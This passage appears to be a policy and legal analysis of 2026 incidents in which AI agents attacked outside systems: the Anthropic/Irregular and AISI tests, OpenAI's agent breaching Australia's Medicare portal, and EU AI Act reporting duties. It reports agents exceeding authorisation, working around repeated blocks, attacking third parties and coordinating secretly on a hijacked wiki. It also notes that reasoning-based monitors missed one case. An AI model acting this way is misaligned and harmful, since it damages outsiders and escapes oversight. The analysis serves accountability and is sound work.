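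### Dividing the duties between tester and developer

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. Before restarting the tests, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices, most of which correspond to something that had gone wrong.

| What Anthropic now asks for | Irregular's tests of Claude | AISI's test |
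|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before each evaluation | Open by mistake, and no check caught it | Open on purpose |
| Confirmation that the task is solvable | Some models could not reach the intended target | A faulty prompt made the task look impossible in some runs |
| Limits written as instructions | The prompt claimed there was no internet and set no limits on where to search | No instruction to leave outsiders alone |
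| Live monitoring that can end a run | Nothing that caught the intrusions | General network monitoring, which raised the alarm on 28 July |

The list assigns nearly all the work to the tester. That makes sense for the network, which the developer may never see, but less so for the instructions, because in the Irregular tests Anthropic's own prompt contained the false claim that there was no internet access. A model that finds a connection after being told there is none has some reason to think that whatever it reaches is part of the test. Anthropic now recommends telling a model that it should not use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none.

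Developers can also do more about monitoring than the list implies. Under the new practices, a test environment should normally connect only to the model's own interface, so the developer can see the agent's requests whatever the tester does. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Other new monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Testers who want to measure a model's full hacking ability will object to anything that blocks hacking. A monitor configured with the limits of the exercise avoids most of that objection, since it can allow attacks on the intended target and block attacks on anyone else.

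Developers also need to warn testers of any risks they discover. On 24 July, Anthropic identified the incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and the first unsanctioned action in AISI's test came the next day. In its account of its notifications on 27 July, Anthropic names Irregular and the three affected organisations, but no other tester. Messaging everyone running Mythos 5 without its filters would have taken little effort, and might have led AISI to restrict internet access a few days sooner. AISI already had a public warning from OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, but still left the connection open.

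Ryan and colleagues warn about duties that each party assumes the other is performing, and checking that the network was sealed seems to have been one of them. Nobody outside the two companies can tell whether Irregular or Anthropic had promised to do it, or whether their agreement covered it at all. Contracts between developers and testers are mostly unpublished. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is a sensible way to get repairs done, but a company that lost data still would not know whom to ask for compensation.

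Publishing the safety terms would help, and prices and trade secrets could stay private. The terms would need to specify who verifies the isolation, who watches the runs, who can stop them, and who contacts an outside victim. Anthropic's published practices cover the first three reasonably well but do not specify who must contact the victim.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, became one of these outsiders when a test by Trajectory Labs reached its live website. It has proposed three standards for such tests: consent, monitoring and full reporting. Anthropic's list includes monitoring but not consent or full reporting. The GitHub maintainer had not agreed to take part in a government experiment, and the companies in the Irregular cases did not know that a test was under way. Testers cannot ask everyone an agent might contact on the internet, so in practice a consent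 rule would mean blocking access to any system whose owner has not agreed. This is stricter than telling the model to behave.

Full reporting matters most to the people who were attacked. Two of the organisations in the Claude cases did not know anything had happened until Anthropic contacted them. A reporting deadline that ran only from discovery would have credited Anthropic with giving notice in three days, but would have done nothing about the months before discovery. Reporting deadlines therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor.

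Both sides have since described demanding duties for themselves. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic writes that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail. These duties rightly overlap. In July, AISI relied on the model's training, Anthropic relied on the isolation of Irregular's machines, and neither had a second layer that worked.

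### When the tester is part of the government

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Dunton (2026) notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. It describes its mission as equipping governments with an understanding of advanced AI. Although it is not a regulator, its findings can inform the rules that developers and testers will have to follow. It would have an interest in any rules on testing, because they would either apply to its own work or exempt it.

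The July incident shows why that is awkward. AISI's own guidelines recommend fitting a sandbox to the design of the test, but its staff left this one open to the internet. Its August report presents the episode as the kind of behaviour the institute exists to uncover, "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation". The discovery was valuable, but the evaluation was not controlled in the way that mattered to the maintainer. That description should invite suspicion from a public laboratory just as it would from a private one. Under Thompson's advice to separate conflicting duties, someone other than AISI would set the containment rules for AISI's tests and check that it follows them.

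A public tester also has advantages. AISI published its mistakes within a week of finding them, while Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions four months after they happened. One case proves little, but an institute with no product to sell has less to lose by being candid than a developer or a testing company that needs the developer's business.

AISI does depend on developers for permission to test their models, and it can switch off their filters because it is what it calls a trusted testing partner. Under Anthropic's new practices, a tester who needs internet access for an unreleased model must work out with Anthropic whether the two can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. This is a reasonable safety measure after July, but applying it to AISI would give a company some say over how a government examines its product. Having an independent engineer certify the test environment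 could provide the same protection without that influence.

The British state is also more directly answerable for AISI's tests than it would be for a private laboratory's. When a company's test intrudes on people abroad, its government can reply that it did not run the test and took reasonable care to supervise the company. Britain could not say that about a test by AISI, a government institute whose staff chose the settings and started the runs.

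For now, the outside check on all of this is METR, the non-profit that also studied OpenAI's agents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and can be extended. The agreement also allows employees to share confidential information. AISI is giving METR transcripts and access for a separate review. METR has no legal power over Anthropic or AISI, so AISI, a government institute that made a serious mistake, is relying on an investigator it invited in, as the companies it tests do.

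## Australia's Medicare portal: telling a foreign government

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The Australian government learned about it from an email in September. The organisations that Claude and Gemini had broken into were mostly private companies, but here OpenAI owed a warning to a foreign government.

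Most details of the timing come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline. Australian ministers usually date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened.

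### What the agent did

OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicines. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent ran into repeated blocks and worked around them until it reached both public and non-public files.

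According to OpenAI's email, the model found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

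Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He compared it to something behind a fence that was not very high, but he was worried that the agent had climbed the fence without anyone asking it to.

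The government relied heavily on OpenAI for this account. Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, helped with a forensic investigation. Such an investigation can recover traces on the server, but only OpenAI had the agent's instructions and reasoning.

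OpenAI has less of an excuse here than it had for the attack on Hugging Face. A developer has some reason to switch off safeguards for a hacking test, but none for a question about medicine spending. Yet Information Age reports that this agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Other government sites were involved too. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models accessed systems at four agencies in June.

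### The 83 days before OpenAI's email

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. The public found out two weeks later.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had yet to document the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew and had not told Australia |
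| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news travelled from a mailbox to the Prime Minister's office |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The government gathered facts and prepared its announcement |

OpenAI and Australia's agencies both failed to detect the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, which it began because of the Hugging Face incident. If Hugging Face had not caught the intruders in July, OpenAI might not have looked. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who regarded the time both sides took to detect the breach as the main lesson of the case.

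The next 29 days are harder to defend. OpenAI said it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In July it had warned JFrog within a day, and Anthropic had begun contacting its victims before finishing its own search.

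The delay also left the website exposed. The agent had found a way to run instructions on a government server, and an attacker could have found it too. OpenAI knew about the weakness for four weeks before Services Australia did. A few sentences in August would have been enough for the agency to take the portal offline, and OpenAI could have sent the full account later.

Marles said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not raised the matter when they met in person earlier in September.

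OpenAI was largely free to choose when to report the incident. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report when its AI system breaks out and attacks someone. Some state laws set reporting deadlines, but no known case has clearly met their definitions.

### Nine days inside the Australian government

OpenAI's five-paragraph email arrived at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, at an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia's security team opened it 35 and a half hours later, at 2.12pm on Friday, during what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. A check on Thursday afternoon should have found the email, so either the check missed it or nobody did one.

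After the weekend the team began testing whether the reported weakness was real. On Monday the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives an early warning of "a potential vulnerability". On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed it, with help from staff who are employed to attack the agency's own systems, and the agency told ASD's cyber security centre. Gallagher heard about it at the end of that week. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of it that weekend, nine days after the email.

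OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, 12 days later. Government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

The security team seems to have treated the email as an ordinary vulnerability report. People who write to such an address have usually found a flaw, and the sensible response is to check that it exists. OpenAI used the same channel and much of the same vocabulary to report that its own system had already exploited a flaw, which made the message easier to underrate. But the email did state that an OpenAI model was responsible, and anyone who read that on Friday could have telephoned ASD.

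The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led an official review of the response. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also finds that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so nobody considered the wider policy questions early on.

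Services Australia and ASD both helped with this review, so they took part in judging their own handling of the email. This is a milder version of the problem with OpenAI's investigation of itself. In the review's favour, another department was in charge and the findings are unflattering to the government.

### What a working contact point needs

A developer can warn a foreign government only if someone there is ready to receive the warning, so the affected state has a duty to maintain a working contact point. Australia performed this duty badly. Services Australia's security operations centre is staffed day and night, but it apparently did not monitor the tip-off inbox. OpenAI could also have rung the 24-hour telephone line that ASD runs for cyber incidents.

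The delay probably did little damage here because the agent had left the server in June, but it could matter a great deal if an agent were still inside. An intrusion as fast as the one at Hugging Face would have spread through several systems long before anyone opened the email.

Governments already have ways to contact one another. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that includes Australia and the United States, requires each member to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day so that police can request evidence. In 2024, members of the United Nations set up a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. Neither system was designed for a company that has to tell a foreign agency what its own software has done.

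A state could publish one telephone number and one address for reporting incidents at any of its agencies, since a developer in California cannot be expected to know which part of the Australian government owns a particular server. The person answering would need the authority to call in the affected agency's staff at any hour and alert a minister. A short form could cover details that a standard report of a software flaw need not include: whether the intrusion is still going on, which model carried it out, whether anyone instructed it to, and who else may be affected.

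The sender should also have to do more. If a notice counted only once a person had acknowledged it, a company that heard nothing within a few hours would have to call. A government could then stall by not answering, so the rule could also accept repeated attempts through two different channels, which a company can easily document.

PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review covered reporting pathways and thresholds, escalation between agencies, and what AI companies should have to report. The review recommends better information sharing among the technical agencies and with the National Cyber Security Coordinator. That would address the days after 15 September, but it would not have led anyone to open the email sooner.

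### The rebuke and the apology

Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, three days after Australia had joined 21 other countries in calling for global oversight of AI. He had just spoken to Altman by telephone. He said he had expressed "extreme concern", that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and that notifying it by email to a public mailbox was unacceptable. Altman was also in New York, and the day before had asked the UN Security Council for strong global standards.

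The criticism was fair, but Albanese was less direct about his own government's part. When a journalist asked how long the government had taken to retrieve the email from the mailbox, he cited the 15 September report to ASD but did not say when anyone had first read the email.

He announced the review, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should investigate. The government, which was responsible for the portal's security, closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It also ordered departments to urgently check the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports.

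OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models accessed government websites without authorisation and that it "should have handled our response better". It promised to strengthen its safeguards, help with Australia's cyber defences, and work with the government on how developers should identify and disclose such behaviour. It also set up an Australian taskforce.

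On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). OpenAI conceded there that its initial responses "fell short", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Altman did not attend. A parliament has little power to summon an executive who lives in another country.

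### The legislation planned for 2027

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but did not at first release the findings behind them. The title of Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) somewhat overstates the commitment, since the review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*, connects the recommendations to unsettled questions about developers' accountability. The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and a firm duty to report would have to appear there.

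Another recommendation is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. Hacking laws generally punish people who mean to break in. Fischer and Presta note that the main American statute requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, which is difficult when nobody told the agent to do it. A failure to prevent offence avoids this problem because liability depends on whether the company had adequate procedures. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty if an employee or agent commits bribery for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures in place. Parliament would have to adapt the offence for AI, because it relies on a person having committed a crime, which an AI agent cannot do.

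Australia would also have to enforce the law against a company in California. International law generally allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory, but Australian officials cannot search an office in San Francisco. PM&C acknowledges this problem and recommends encouraging developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage" over them. A company with staff, contracts and data centres in a country has more reason to obey its laws. But a government competing for those investments may hesitate to fine the investor. The review also suggests seconding officials to AI companies. They would learn a lot there, but could become reluctant to upset a possible employer.

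### When a company's conduct counts as its state's

Australia complained to OpenAI. It could in principle have made a claim against the United States, the company's home state, but only if the United States had broken an obligation it owed to Australia.

Under international law, a state is responsible for its own conduct. The standard rules for whose conduct counts as the state's are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The acts of any state organ count. A private company's acts count if the company was using governmental powers given to it by law, if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

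The International Court of Justice has applied the control test strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it declined to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because nobody had shown that American officials had effective control of the operations in which they took place. More rarely, a state becomes responsible by adopting other people's conduct afterwards. In 1980 the court held Iran responsible for the continued occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, which militants had begun on their own, because Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to keep it going.

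OpenAI's agent was researching medicine spending for OpenAI. If the US government gave no instructions for that work and did not endorse the result, none of the rules makes the breach an act of the United States. Licensing a company or buying its products does not amount to control. The UK AI Security Institute's July test is different because the institute is an organ of the British state. But no court has yet decided how the rules apply when an AI agent chooses the target.

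### Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel

A state can also be responsible for what it failed to do about someone else's conduct. Under the duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. A state that took those steps is not in breach merely because harm occurred.

In the most cited early case, a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. In 1941 the tribunal decided that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, where the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set up a system for controlling the emissions,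 including instruments to measure them.

The *Corfu Channel* case came before the International Court of Justice soon afterwards. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible anyway, because the mines could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the approaching ships. It cited every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to the rights of others.

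Knowledge was therefore essential, and the court refused to presume that Albania had it merely because Albania controlled the waters. But the court let Britain rely on inference to prove it, since a state that suffers harm usually cannot collect evidence inside another state's territory. Australia was in a similar position because it had no access to OpenAI's records.

### Applying the duty to the Medicare breach

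For a claim based on *Corfu Channel*, Australia would have to show that the United States knew, or perhaps should have known, about the danger. That would be difficult to show for June, because OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face attack until 21 July. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in May, but that does not by itself show that the US government knew.

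The argument is stronger after 21 July, because the US government then knew that an American developer's agents had attacked an outside company. It could easily have asked OpenAI to search its records and notify any victims abroad. Still, a general risk that other victims exist is much less specific than a known minefield. The duty to warn Australia about this breach would have arisen only once American officials knew, or had good reason to know, of it.

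But the United States' ignorance was partly its own doing, because it had no federal law that clearly required OpenAI to report. If ignorance were always a defence, a state could avoid the duty by never asking its companies anything. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of international law and cyber operations by an independent group of experts, accepts that a state can breach the duty when it should have known, but rejects a general obligation to monitor networks for threats. A reporting rule for a few large developers would be much less intrusive than monitoring networks. The case for requiring states to adopt one will become stronger as incidents accumulate, though they have no established obligation to do so today.

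The limited harm is a bigger obstacle. The tribunal in *Trail Smelter* required serious consequences, and the *Tallinn Manual* applies a similar threshold to cyber operations. The agent read some program files, took non-sensitive statistics and left a small test file. On the evidence so far, this falls well short of that threshold. Australia would have a plausible argument if the agent had copied patient records or shut down Medicare payments.

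Australia would also have to show that the act was contrary to its rights. Governments disagree about whether breaking into a state's computer without damaging anything violates its sovereignty, and international law has no general ban on spying. An intrusion that only reads files has effects much like those of espionage, even though this agent was not spying for anyone.

States disagree about whether the duty exists at all for cyber operations. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard it as binding. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that there is enough state practice to establish a specific rule, and the United States has not endorsed one. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts, but listed this as a voluntary norm. States that consider the duty binding reply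 that *Corfu Channel* set out a general principle, which needs no separate proof for each new technology. That seems the better reading of the judgment, but the principle has limited practical force against a state that does not accept it.

Australia said in its 2017 cyber strategy that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. By that standard, the United States owed Australia little in June, because OpenAI's agent had entered and left the server before any government knew. The standard does not require a state to find out what its companies' agents have done abroad, or to report it within a fixed time. Treaties impose duties like these for some other hazards, such as nuclear accidents. For AI incidents, Australia would need either a similar agreement with the United States or a law of its own that OpenAI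 has reason to obey.

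## The European Union's AI Act: duties divided by law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to any company that supplies AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

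The Act has separate rules for AI products and for the models inside them. The rules for high-risk systems cover products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage, along with AI in regulated goods such as medical devices. They give duties to both the maker and the user of a product. The rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which many products run, fall almost entirely on the developer.

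### Providers and deployers

The provider of a high-risk system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the hospital example, this is the software firm that built the chatbot, not the company that trained the language model. The provider has most of the duties, which Article 16 sets out. It must manage risks, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, show before sale that it meets the Act's standards, and correct faults after sale.

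The hospital is the deployer, and its duties under Article 26 are lighter. It must follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, watch how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. This is close to BSA's position that each company should be responsible for what it can control.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the hospital had bought a chatbot for booking appointments and then rewritten its instructions so that it also told patients how urgently they needed care. The hospital would now be the provider, quite possibly without noticing, and would have to meet all the requirements of Article 16. The original supplier would have to give it technical information, unless the supplier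 had clearly ruled out such uses.

The company that trained the model must give firms downstream the documentation they need. If the model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the company to evaluate it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

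### Which duties apply now

The model rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, kept those dates but postponed the main high-risk requirements. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

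Article 73, which sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But it binds only providers of those systems, so it will have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. The EU's most precise reporting duties therefore cover products that it does not yet regulate. For the models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026, the Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay".

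### The four clauses of a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- (a) A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
- (b) Critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible. On a literal reading, a power cut that engineers fix within the hour doesn't count.
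- (c) Someone breaches obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Draft guidance from the Commission would limit this to significant interference on a large scale, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains.
- (d) Property or the environment suffers serious harm. The draft guidance considers how significant the damaged property was and whether the damage is permanent, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm.

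The word "indirectly" matters for the hospital, because a chatbot harms a patient only through what the patient does with its advice. All four clauses require actual harm or an actual breach, so they exclude near misses.

For high-risk systems, Article 26 partly fills that gap. A deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system. This duty applies even if no one has been harmed. Article 55 contains no equivalent duty for models.

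### Deadlines and recipients

A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for developers of general-purpose models to report incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has not, so it has only the Act's general duty to report without undue delay.

| Outcome | High-risk system, Article 73 | General-purpose model, code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
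| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

These are outer limits, because Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. It also sets a two-day limit for widespread infringements, which are breaches of EU law that harm people in several member states. Both regimes accept an incomplete first report. OpenAI's wish to finish its investigation before telling Australia would therefore not have excused a late filing in Europe.

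Under Article 73, the reporting period can begin when the deployer learns of the incident, whereas under the code it begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. A hospital that is slow to report an incident to the provider can therefore leave the provider less time to meet the Article 73 deadline.

### A death at the hospital

Suppose the man with chest pain follows the chatbot's advice and dies, and on Monday 6 March 2028 a nurse reads the transcript and links the advice to his death. Assume for now that the chatbot is not legally a medical device.

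The hospital must immediately tell the software firm, and then any importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. It must also take the chatbot offline if the fault could recur in normal use. If the hospital cannot reach the firm, it takes over the firm's duty to report under Article 73.

The software firm must report to the same authority as soon as it suspects that the chatbot contributed to the death, and by 16 March at the latest. It must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule protects the evidence that Brown considers important. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission.

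If the man had survived with serious heart damage, the deadline would have been 21 March. If he had taken a taxi and recovered fully, there would have been no serious incident, but the hospital would still have had to report the risk and stop using the chatbot.

The weak point is communication with the company that trained the model. The software firm must warn its own customers when it corrects or withdraws the product, but other firms' products may run on the same model. Article 25 requires a written agreement under which suppliers give the software firm the information and help it needs to comply. It does not clearly require the software firm to tell the model's developer about a death. A well-drafted contract would add that requirement. Without it, the developer may never learn that its own duty to report has arisen.

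If the triage tool is a medical device, as many are, the report of the death goes to the device regulator under separate EU rules with similar deadlines. The AI Act then requires notification only for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but hospital staff will need to know which rules apply before the deadline period starts.

### OpenAI's filings

The Act's first real tests involved its rules for AI models. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. It had confirmed the link on 20 July, so the code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 25 July.

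In another case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that its models had acted in ways nobody intended. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

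News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI filed a report on the wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a report but declined to say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Both refer to what seems to be the same Commission warning, that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of the outlets may have misunderstood which incident the spokesperson meant. Euractiv's account is slightly more credible because it is later and its reporter had been asking the Commission about OpenAI's filings. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with dates.

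In a third incident, in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw in it. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

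Outsiders revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report.

### Information requests, and perhaps an investigation

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models about their security, the access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Separately, the Office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

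The Commission then demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

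Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. It is one in the everyday sense, but the Commission has not opened formal proceedings. In early December, a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg has reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

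### Whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models

OpenAI's filing on Hugging Face does not prove that the law required one, because a cautious company might file anyway. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules. The Act's definition of a provider supports this conclusion. A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a model that never leaves the company may not have a provider in the legal sense.

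The easiest reply is that the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that Sol is a released product, available in Europe, whose developer must report serious incidents. If Sol was already on sale when the test began, the exemption for activity before release cannot cover Sol. This seems right, but it makes the duty to report depend on which models OpenAI happened to use. If OpenAI had run the same test with the research model alone, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but the argument would not apply.

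In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues for a broader reading of the Act, which could also cover models that a company uses only internally. The Act's preamble offers some support for this reading. It treats a developer's own model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a product. It makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that helps to build the next commercial one might not qualify for this exception. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would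 decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

Some critics rely instead on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An escape is hard to fit within that definition, even though the agents did reach the real world.

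The Commission also told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. That makes sense for a model that goes on sale, since its developer must start assessing the risks before launch. But it leaves unclear how the duties apply to a research model that the company shuts down without releasing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which leaves the AI Office's powers over unreleased models open to dispute.

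The Act requires a report only if a model it covers has caused a serious incident. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. It might count as serious harm to property, because the agents copied private code and the company had to repair its systems, or as a breach of data-protection duties if the agents accessed personal data. The code of practice applies more clearly because it explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI's clearest obligation to report therefore came from the code, which it had signed voluntarily.

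The wiki incident is harder to fit under either text. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage there, and a flood of posts on an abandoned site is not obviously serious harm to property. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not have to report the incident. But a regulator would want to know that agents had coordinated in secret for two months, because similar message boards came before the attack on Hugging Face.

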